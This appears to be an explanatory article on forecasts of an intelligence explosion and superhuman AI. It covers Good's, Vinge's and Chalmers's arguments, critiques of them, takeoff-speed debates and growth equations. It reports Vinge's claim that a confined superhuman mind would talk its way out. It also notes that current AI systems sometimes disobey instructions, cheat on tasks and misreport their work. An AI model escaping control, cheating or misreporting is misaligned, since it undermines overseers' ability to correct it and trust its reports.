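# A Rapid Transition to Superhuman AI: Forecasts of Its Timing and the Risks to Society

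## What singularity forecasts claim

A singularity forecast is a prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) will far exceed human intelligence, by some date or through some fast process, and will transform society when it does. Superhuman AI means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A program that beats every chess grandmaster is superhuman only at chess. Mathematicians began to discuss the idea of superhuman AI in the 1950s. It now matters to business and public policy because leading AI companies openly aim to automate their own AI research.

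### Explosion and singularity

The central argument comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good reasoned that once people have a machine good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" follows and machines take over all the problems of science and technology. The better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could, that machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow. Good also thought it more likely than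 not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one did, but the argument about what would happen afterwards does not depend on the date.

Researchers now use the term more narrowly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Unlike Good's definition, this one specifies a rate, so people can in principle check whether such an acceleration is happening.

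The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of a founder of modern computing, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology. Progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam paraphrases the conversation, so the phrase may be as much his as von Neumann's. The passage does not mention intelligent machines. In his own essay, *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann worried that industrial technology was running out of geographical and political room, a concern about technology in general.

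The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge combined the two ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Von Neumann seemed to Vinge to be thinking of ordinary progress, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. It could come from computers that "wake up", from large networks together with their users, from very close links between people and machines, or from biological improvements to the human brain. Vinge drew an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas humans can test possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that superhuman minds would be ahead of us by a similar margin. He called the event a singularity because at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and expected it between 2005 and 2030.

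Vinge's "singularity" therefore describes a limit on human foresight. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity in an equation reaches infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the mathematical meaning and notes that futurists have applied the word to various kinds of pivotal moments. A forecast of a singularity in Vinge's sense can be correct even if nothing becomes infinite.

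### Five separate claims

Writers on the subject often run several predictions together. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, treat "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as names for one chain of events, in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. A full singularity forecast contains five claims:

1. Superhuman AI is possible.
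2. It will arrive by a certain date.
3. The passage from roughly human-level AI to superhuman AI will be fast.
4. AI improving AI is what will make it fast.
5. Nobody can predict or control what follows.

People most often confuse the date with the speed. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Somebody who expects human-level AI in 2028 but superhuman AI only in the 2040s, because each further step needs new chip factories, is forecasting a short timeline with a slow takeoff. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes a scenario with a similar delay. AI takes over AI research, but progress at first runs at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later, when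 machines also build the chips.

The opposite combination, a late date and a fast takeoff, is just as coherent, and one of Vinge's remarks leads to it. Vinge thought that the software for a thinking machine might be hard to write, with many false starts, and so might arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the human brain. Because powerful hardware would already be plentiful, the first working program could run at once in many copies or at many times human speed, so a long delay would make the takeoff faster. In this case, too, much of the initial speed would come from existing hardware, with no need for AI to improve AI.

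People can also agree that AI is improving AI and disagree about whether this makes progress fast. The process is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term Ord uses whether humans still do almost all of the work or none of it, and whether the gains fizzle out or explode. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop on the subject for researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Participants agreed that the leading companies were using their own models to build better ones. Those with strong views on the future mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress that levels off much earlier. Some observers compare AI research tools to the spreadsheet, which made office work faster without setting off a chain reaction.

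Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, regards an AI-driven singularity as a real prospect but argues that the AI methods of the time could not reach it. Erden's reasons include that neural networks tend to lose what they knew when they train on something new, and that models cannot learn from kinds of data missing from their training sets. Erden considered the second limitation a serious barrier to expanding human knowledge. The mathematical results of autumn 2026, described below, are strong evidence against this second point, at least in mathematics, but they do not settle the first.

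Good and Vinge disagreed about control. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". So Good thought the explosion was close to certain but its outcome was open. Vinge replied that such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. Vinge also thought that locking it up would fail, because a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to talk its way out. Vinge was arguing here against the engineer Eric Drexler, who also expected superhuman machines soon but thought that rules or physical confinement could make them safe to use. People may also be able to control a machine whose behavior they cannot predict. For example, anyone can switch off a strong chess program without being able to predict its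 moves.

### How developers build current AI

The claim that AI will speed up its own development is hard to judge without some idea of what that development involves. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units. Numbers called weights set how strongly each unit influences the others, and a model is essentially a very large set of these weights.

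A training program sets the network's weights automatically. It feeds the network an example, measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, then repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The first stage, pretraining, gives the model broad knowledge from text, images and other material. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the next stage, post-training, developers refine the model for particular uses. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training program rewards good attempts. It works especially well where a computer can check the result, such as a mathematical answer or code that must pass a test.

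Progress comes from three ingredients:

- *Data* are the examples and practice tasks from which the model learns.
- *Algorithms* are the procedures for training and running it.
- *Compute* is the computing hardware and the operations it performs.

A better algorithm can reach the same ability with fewer operations, which researchers call a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Such gains let a company produce more capable models, or run more copies of the ones it has, without adding chips. More compute also helps after training, because many recent models work through a problem in a long series of steps before they answer, and do better the more steps they take.

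An AI agent is a model with tools attached, such as a web browser, a memory and the means to run programs. Given a goal, it plans a step, carries it out, looks at the result and continues, sometimes for hours or days. AI now does research on AI through such agents. Toner and colleagues divide that research into two broad kinds of work. Scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve scarce compute. Engineers write the code, monitor the experiments and fix what breaks. When the workshop met in 2025, AI helped most with engineering. One participant from a leading company had used its AI tools to generate about a thousand new practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

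### Three feedback loops

Forethought distinguishes three loops through which such work can feed back into AI. They differ in what AI would have to do and how long each round would take.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in each round | Rough room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a new leading model; less for post-training | A trillionfold |
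| Chip design | Research at firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work, with robots | Years to build a factory | A hundred-thousandfold, using energy captured on Earth |

The last column shows how much each loop might multiply the useful computation behind AI before reaching physical limits. These numbers are very uncertain. The software figure, for instance, is based on the assumptions that the first AI to match top human experts will need about 100,000 times as many operations to train as a human brain uses in learning, and that software could then become about ten million times more efficient than the brain.

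The software loop could run fastest mainly because it does not have to wait for anything physical. A new chip design does not help AI research until a factory has produced the chips, but a company can use a better model in its own research almost as soon as the model exists. Software research is also likely to be fully automated first. It takes place entirely on computers, many of its results are easy to measure, and AI companies have detailed records of how their own staff do it. Much of the knowledge behind chip design, by contrast, passes from master to apprentice inside other firms. Automating chip production requires capable robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

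If this software loop alone were strong enough, it would produce a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, data and code accelerate progress while the stock of chips stays fixed. Each round would still take time. A three-month training run is hard to reconcile with the more dramatic scenarios, such as one Vinge mentions in which the world changes within hours, although post-training can improve an existing model much sooner. If the software loop were too weak, AI might still accelerate its own progress by improving chip design, or both chip design and production. Forethought expects these wider explosions to begin less suddenly. An argument against a software explosion therefore affects the expected speed and timing, but does not rule out the other kinds.

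### Where AI stands in December 2026

Impressions of AI go out of date quickly. At the end of 2025, most experts still said AI could not solve mathematical problems that need a novel insight. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge produced the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), the Riemann hypothesis is the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems that mathematicians have solved with AI since September.

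The best AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, Chan and colleagues report, whereas in 2023 they managed only tasks lasting seconds. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with humans still directing the work. Most of this speed-up came from models that Anthropic had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so the products on sale are a poor guide to what the companies have.

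None of this amounts to superhuman AI. The same systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, and OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging problems that the company's experienced researchers can solve. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability to prove great theorems does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could settle the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. Chan and colleagues also think AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond.

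## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

Good stated the argument for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences. Most later writers defend or attack a more careful version by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of ability. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. AI++ is a demanding form of superhuman AI. The argument then runs as follows:

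1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, people or machines will soon extend it to AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, because AI+ can design better AI, which can design better AI in turn.
4. Nothing defeats the process.
5. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Chalmers's fourth premise qualifies the other three with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a ban. Chalmers reads the first premise as meaning "within centuries" and "soon" as meaning "within decades", although he thinks years would be a reasonable guess for the later steps.

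### Why "unquestionably" is too strong

Good's ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a better designer than any person. If people designed it, then it can design a machine better than any they can, and therefore better than itself. This first step nearly follows from Good's definition, but the definition compares the machine with individuals, whereas thousands of people develop AI over decades. A machine could be a better designer than each of them and still achieve less than all of them together.

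The second step does not follow, because it requires the second machine to be a better designer than the first, and Good's definition compares machines only with people. Good also infers what would happen from what a machine could design, which assumes that someone wants the next machine and can build it. Finally, "explosion" implies speed, but his premises include nothing about how long each design takes.

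### Reaching human level and passing it

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain appears to be a physical machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers, including John Searle, argue that a simulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence through behavior alone, since a machine that merely behaves like a superintelligent one would still transform the world. The premise could fail if a nonphysical process that no machine can copy helps produce human behavior, but Chalmers sees little evidence for one. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised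 to see it within three decades.

The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot refine it to have cleverer children. Simulating a brain has a similar limit, because copying a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the algorithm or add data and compute. All of today's leading systems were built with machine learning, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

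One reason for doubt, which the economist Bryan Caplan gives in *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, is that adults with high IQs do not become more intelligent over time, even when they spend their lives studying intelligence. But people cannot edit their own brains or train an improved copy, whereas the developers of a neural network can do both, so Caplan's observation is better evidence about brains than about intelligence in general. A critic could still argue that humans are close to the highest possible intelligence, but Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had reached an upper limit so recently. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis also suggests that human mathematicians, at least, were not near such a limit.

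### Is intelligence a single quantity?

All these premises rely on the phrase "more intelligent". The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk. His account of the talk was published by IEET, an institute concerned with emerging technologies. The 2010 paper does define the terms, but only by assuming that every system has a place on one scale of intelligence. Today's AI fits badly on such a scale. Leading systems can prove famous theorems but still fail at some debugging, so it is unclear whether they are below AI, above it or already AI+.

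The argument depends on the size of each step in intelligence, so agreeing on a ranking would not be enough. Suppose four successive machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on some test, each doubling the score of the last. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each improves on the last by a fixed amount. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another. He therefore restricts it to scales that fit our intuitive sense of what counts as far more intelligent.

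His better solution is to drop the word "intelligence" altogether. The argument needs only some ability G, such as programming, for which two things are true:

- People can create a system with more G than they have themselves. Say it has δ times as much, where δ is greater than 1.
- The ability to create systems with G rises at least in proportion to G.

The new system has δ times as much G as people have, so it can create a system with at least δ times its own G, and that system can do the same. After n generations, G is at least δⁿ times the human level. If δ is 1.1, a gain of 10% per generation, G passes a hundred times the human level in the 49th generation.

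People mostly care about G because of what comes with it. Chalmers therefore adds a second ability H, such as scientific reasoning, and assumes that a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. This may be true of only some abilities, and Chalmers finds it more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. An explosion in programming ability might also produce systems that are mediocre at diplomacy. Chalmers answers that these systems need not be good diplomats themselves, as long as they can build a system that is.

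This version is easier to test because researchers can measure programming ability much more directly than general intelligence. It also shows how much the argument depends on the second condition in the list, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.

### Does each gain produce an equal gain?

Summaries of the argument can hide this condition. Prinz (2012), a philosopher replying to Chalmers, summarises the third premise as a simple induction: given AI of degree n, we can expect AI of degree n+1 eventually, whatever n is. But very different outcomes are possible even if every generation can build a better one. The table shows three cases in which the first gain is 10% and every later generation improves on its predecessor.

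| Gain in successive generations | Total after 10 generations | Total after 49 generations | Generations needed for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 times | 107 times | 49 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | About 60 billion billion |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (halving each time) | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | Never |

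The third case is Chalmers's own example of how the thesis could fail. The machines keep improving but never get more than about 21% beyond their starting point. In the second case, improvement has no upper limit, but it still wouldn't count as an explosion.

In a brief defence of proportionality, Chalmers suggests that a 10% increase in abilities related to intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a next increase of more than 10%. He adds that Alan Turing, a founder of computing, was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet this made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

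The philosopher David Thorstad gives the most detailed criticism of this step in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad points out that the Turing example comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high through dozens of later generations. It is also a mistake to equate intelligence with skill at design, as the example does. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, and Turing's achievement is itself a reason to think his skill at design was far above average. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

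These criticisms succeed, and the Turing example gives the thesis almost no support. The last criticism matters less than it did, because AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. This shows that AI systems have some skill at design, but not that this skill rises in proportion to their other abilities.

A simple model by the computational biologist Hendrik Luuk shows one way proportionality could fail. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) separates intelligence from knowledge and defines intelligence as skill at choosing which hypothesis to test next. At each step, an agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, and otherwise picks one at random. A perfect chooser (β = 1) can be at most ten times as fast as one with β = 0.1, however many useless hypotheses there are, because choosing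 well avoids wasted tests but doesn't make each test quicker. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect chooser needed about 9 units of time to finish when tests were quick, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. The model shows that better judgment is not the same as faster progress, though the limit is partly a result of its definitions, since a more intelligent researcher might also invent quicker tests or run many at once.

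### Thorstad's wider case, and the replies

Thorstad also has five general reasons to doubt rapid, sustained growth in machine intelligence:

- An extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
- Energy, capital and the laws of physics impose limits.
- Large increases in computing power have produced much smaller increases in performance.

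He concludes that defenders have not given enough evidence to justify much confidence in an intelligence explosion, but he does not claim that one is physically impossible.

Thorstad emphasises that proportionality is unlikely to hold through long processes of self-improvement, but Chalmers's side has a good reply. Chalmers agrees that it may not hold for ever or for every possible system. His argument needs it to hold only for one kind of system, and only until that system is far beyond human level, which takes about 49 generations at 10% improvement per generation. Limits on growth therefore refute the argument only if they arrive before then.

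Thorstad argues that ideas becoming harder to find is a feature of research problems, so it would affect AI researchers as much as human ones. But he accepts that it concerns the results of a fixed amount of research, and that AI could supply more. Progress can speed up even while each discovery becomes harder, if research effort grows quickly enough to compensate. Only measurements of both rates can show which effect is stronger.

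The disagreement about computing power and performance is partly about scales. Thorstad observes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess, protein folding and weather prediction. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither the rating nor the odds is the correct measure of intelligence. The argument depends on how much a given improvement adds to a system's ability to design the next one, which chess ratings don't measure.

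Thorstad makes a similar criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom models the rate of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. To get the most dramatic kind of explosion, he assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. His evidence is that computing capacity used to double about every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort grew, and that by 2014 each doubling of chip capacity needed about 18 times as much research as in 1971. This points to rising recalcitrance, at least for hardware.

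### What could stop the process

Even if all the design premises are true, an intelligence explosion might not happen. Chalmers thinks the most likely reason is that people, or the machines themselves, would choose not to continue. Governments might forbid the next step, or an AI+ might see that creating a successor is not in its interest. Disasters and shortages could also stop the process. Chalmers expects there to be enough energy for many generations, but notes that most feedback loops in nature end when some resource runs out.

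Competition makes a voluntary stop less likely. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might try to prevent AI+, they agreed that it would not, because a foreign power might then create it first. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) calls this mechanism a "competition explosion" and traces it to Vinge. It also stresses that such forecasts depend on assumptions about history and human behavior, on which technical experts have no special authority. The fourth premise depends particularly on assumptions of this kind.

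### One project or a whole economy?

Chalmers doesn't specify in his argument who builds each generation of AI. One company might do it alone, or thousands of firms might contribute. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden takeoff.

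Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that wants investors to fund a set of tools for improving its own tools. It plans to keep the main improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson thought the closest real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating any industry. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

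Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was incomplete because better software helped the engineers but didn't change their brains. He saw the same pattern throughout history. Evolution shapes animals, which rarely change how evolution works, and science has not yet redesigned the human brains that produce it. An AI that could rewrite its own code, however, would be improving the thing that makes the improvements. It would achieve little until its ability passed some threshold, after which its growth would be runaway.

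Hanson tested this idea against history. If changes to the thinking process cause the great accelerations, then writing should explain the rise of farming, and scientific thinking should explain the rise of industry. Hanson found neither plausible. He thought farming more likely arose once people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place, and industry arose once economies were large enough to support networks of specialists. He added that being able to rewrite yourself does not give you the wisdom to do it well. Yudkowsky answered that population and output are poor measures of innovation. For example, wolves that evolve to hunt better but need more food may end up fewer in number. This objection weakens Hanson's test, but it also leaves Yudkowsky's theory without an agreed test.

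They agreed more about what would let one project pull ahead. Hanson listed conditions that widen the gap between competitors, such as a few crucial design choices or early wins that make later wins easier. Information leaks and shared technical standards narrow it. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added how quickly a project can use its output in its next round of work.

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em*, that describes the scenario he doubts. In it, a small team and a single AI system start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then find one big innovation in software architecture. Hanson's picture has held up better in one respect, because today's leading companies need too many chips for training to start small. But these companies also use their strongest models internally before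 releasing them, much as UberTool planned to do, so a large company could still pull ahead without outsiders seeing it.

### Why a "slow" takeoff is still fast

The AI researcher Paul Christiano revived the debate a decade later in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He contrasts a "fast takeoff", in which a small group makes a breakthrough, with a continuous acceleration spread over many developers. He expects continuous acceleration because a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself. By this reasoning, someone would first build AI that is a little less than superhuman, and that AI would already transform the world.

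Christiano also defined "slow takeoff" in a way that can be tested against economic data. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The word "slow" is misleading, because a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, whereas the world economy grows by about 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double. If the one-year doubling came immediately afterwards, the economy would quadruple in five years, and the takeoff would still count as slow. Bostrom uses the term differently, so a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition could be moderate by his. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, a slow takeoff on Bostrom's scale lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

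A transition that starts gradually can also end abruptly. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains that early AI speeds up research a little, while later AI might do most of it, so the final stages would take far less time than the early ones.

Steady progress in AI may even fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, human output stays at 100 units, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI also produces 100 units, because total output then rises from 200 to 400. Four years earlier, AI produced only about 1 unit, so the total had grown from 101 to 200, just short of the doubling that the test requires. If AI output grew tenfold a year, the economy would expand by only about 12% in the four years before its first one-year doubling. The economy would seem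 to take off almost without warning, even though AI output had grown at a constant rate throughout. Economic growth is therefore an unreliable early sign of rapid progress in AI.

### What logic can establish

Chalmers's argument shows by logic alone that an ability will go far beyond the human level if three conditions hold: each increase in the ability brings at least a proportional increase in the capacity to create more of it, people can start this process, and nothing interrupts it. This holds whether or not intelligence is a single quantity. The argument does not show whether any real ability meets these conditions, how far other abilities would follow, or whether the process would take weeks or decades.

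To settle most of what remains, researchers would need to measure how much a better model contributes to building the next one, how that contribution changes over several generations, and how long each generation takes. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up is evidence of this kind, but it covers only one company and one year. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example therefore applies to it as well, because a high rate of progress at one time does not establish the rate at other times.

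## When accelerating growth becomes a mathematical singularity

Most formal models of recursive self-improvement build on one equation, which links the speed of progress to the level AI has already reached:

rate of improvement = k × A^p

A is a measure of AI capability, k sets the general pace, and p is the growth exponent. When A doubles, the rate of improvement rises by a factor of 2^p. That factor is 2 if p is 1, about 1.74 if p is 0.8, and about 2.30 if p is 1.2.

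The value of p determines how relative growth, meaning the rate of improvement as a percentage of the current level, changes as A rises. If p is below 1, A keeps rising but its percentage growth slows. If p equals 1, the percentage stays the same, which is exponential growth, like compound interest. If p is above 1, the percentage rises with A, and A reaches infinity at a definite date. This is hyperbolic growth, and the date is a mathematical singularity.

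### A worked example

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is the natural logarithm of 3 (about 1.10), so that capability triples every year when p is 1. The table shows what happens to A.

| Time | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 years | 6.2 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 years | 13 | 27 | 217 |
| 4 years | 23 | 81 | 38,000 |
| 4.5 years | 31 | 140 | 5.6 billion |
| About 4.55 years | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

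The solution for p = 1.2 is A = 1/(1 − 0.2kt)^5, with t in years. The denominator reaches zero when kt = 5, after 4.55 years. The first doubling takes about seven months, and each later one takes 13% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 4.55 years, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1. At p = 1 every doubling takes about seven and a half months, so infinitely many would take forever. At p = 0.8 each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

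At p = 1.2, relative growth reaches ten times its initial rate by about year 4.1, when A has reached 100,000. A then grows from 100,000 to infinity in the remaining five and a half months. But after the first year the three values of A are only 2.7, 3 and 3.5, which could be hard to tell apart with a rough measure of AI capability.

### Why small differences in p matter so much

In this example, a millionfold improvement takes about 68 years at p = 0.8, 12.6 years at p = 1 and 4.3 years at p = 1.2. An error in k matters much less, since doubling k would only halve each of these times. The date of the singularity is just as sensitive to p. It is 4.55 years away at p = 1.2, 9.1 years at p = 1.1 and 91 years at p = 1.01, and at p = 1 there is no singularity.

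Ord shows how such an exponent could arise when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. In this model A is the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. Here λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and less if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. So p is above 1 only if λ is greater than β, meaning that the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the research.

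Nobody knows these quantities precisely. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates a closely related ratio at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. This ratio must also exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, so the interval includes both a slowdown and an explosion.

### The equations of Solomonoff and Moravec

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, credit the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth in AI self-improvement. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts from the moment when machines can do computer science about as well as people. His model has two linked parts:

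- The research community, human and artificial together, has size c, which starts at 1. It grows as fast as spending on AI can buy new artificial researchers.
- The computing power that a dollar buys improves at a rate proportional to c. With the original community it doubles every four years, and with a community twice as large it doubles every two.

More researchers make computing cheaper, so the same budget buys more researchers. When Solomonoff combined the two parts, the growth of c depended on c squared, so for a large community the model behaves like the equation above with p = 2. The community becomes infinite at any level of spending, and spending affects the date less than one might expect. If the annual budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at initial prices, the singularity comes in under five years. With a tenth of that budget it comes in about 11 years,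 and with a hundredth in a little over 21.

Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations no longer hold, and that the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. He admitted that "infinity is a bit high" but thought the research community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years.

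The roboticist Hans Moravec reached the same exponent in a different way. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If a constant number of humans do the research, knowledge grows at a constant rate and computer speed grows exponentially, as it did for decades under Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then their speed increases at a rate proportional to its square.

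Moravec called his own assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. He therefore weakened the link between knowledge and speed, but the singularity remained in most versions. It disappeared when speed was proportional to knowledge (p = 1). In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) then solved the equation for exponents slightly above 1 and found that there is always a singularity, "just far away". The p = 1.2 column in the table is one of these solutions.

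### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

If the equation has a power of A on its right-hand side, accelerating growth must reach infinity. In August 2026 Ord examined how far this result depends on the choice of equation. There is no particular reason for AI research to follow a power law, so he replaced k × A^p with a general function f(A), which can be any relationship between the level of capability and the rate of improvement.

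The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the rate of improvement at that level. Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

A reaches infinity at time t* if the total is finite, but never does if the total is infinite. The function must also stay above zero throughout, since otherwise growth stops before A reaches infinity.

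Ord's main example is f(A) = A log A. The relative growth rate is then log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the time taken by the nth doubling is roughly proportional to 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is infinite, so A remains finite at every date. This is doubly exponential growth, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially.

Growth that never becomes infinite can still be very fast. The example above starts at A = 1, where log A is zero, so growth under A log A would never begin. Moravec had already solved a version that avoids this, A × (1 + log A). With k = ln 3, it takes A from 1 to about 7 after one year, 3,000 after two and 200 billion after three. By year 4.55, A is about 10^64. The p = 1.2 curve overtakes it only in the last thousandth of a second before its singularity.

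Real research could follow such a pattern if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the community grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its size. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known populariser of the singularity, preferred this form for a similar reason and found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But Ord accepts that the range of functions between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that duplicated work or harder research could easily push growth out of it. He would have left the case to a footnote, except that the equation also omits the time each round of improvement takes.

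### Generation time

In the equations so far, every improvement starts to speed up research immediately. In practice, somebody has to build, train and test the improved system first. Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. A smooth curve describes such short steps well, but many of the loops in AI research take months or years.

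If the generation time is fixed, a singularity is impossible however large the gains are. Only a limited number of rounds can finish before any given date, and each one adds a finite amount. The same is true if the generation time falls but can never go below some minimum. Ord proves that a singularity in this setting needs two things:

- The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Rounds of six months, three months, six weeks and so on would all be over within a year.
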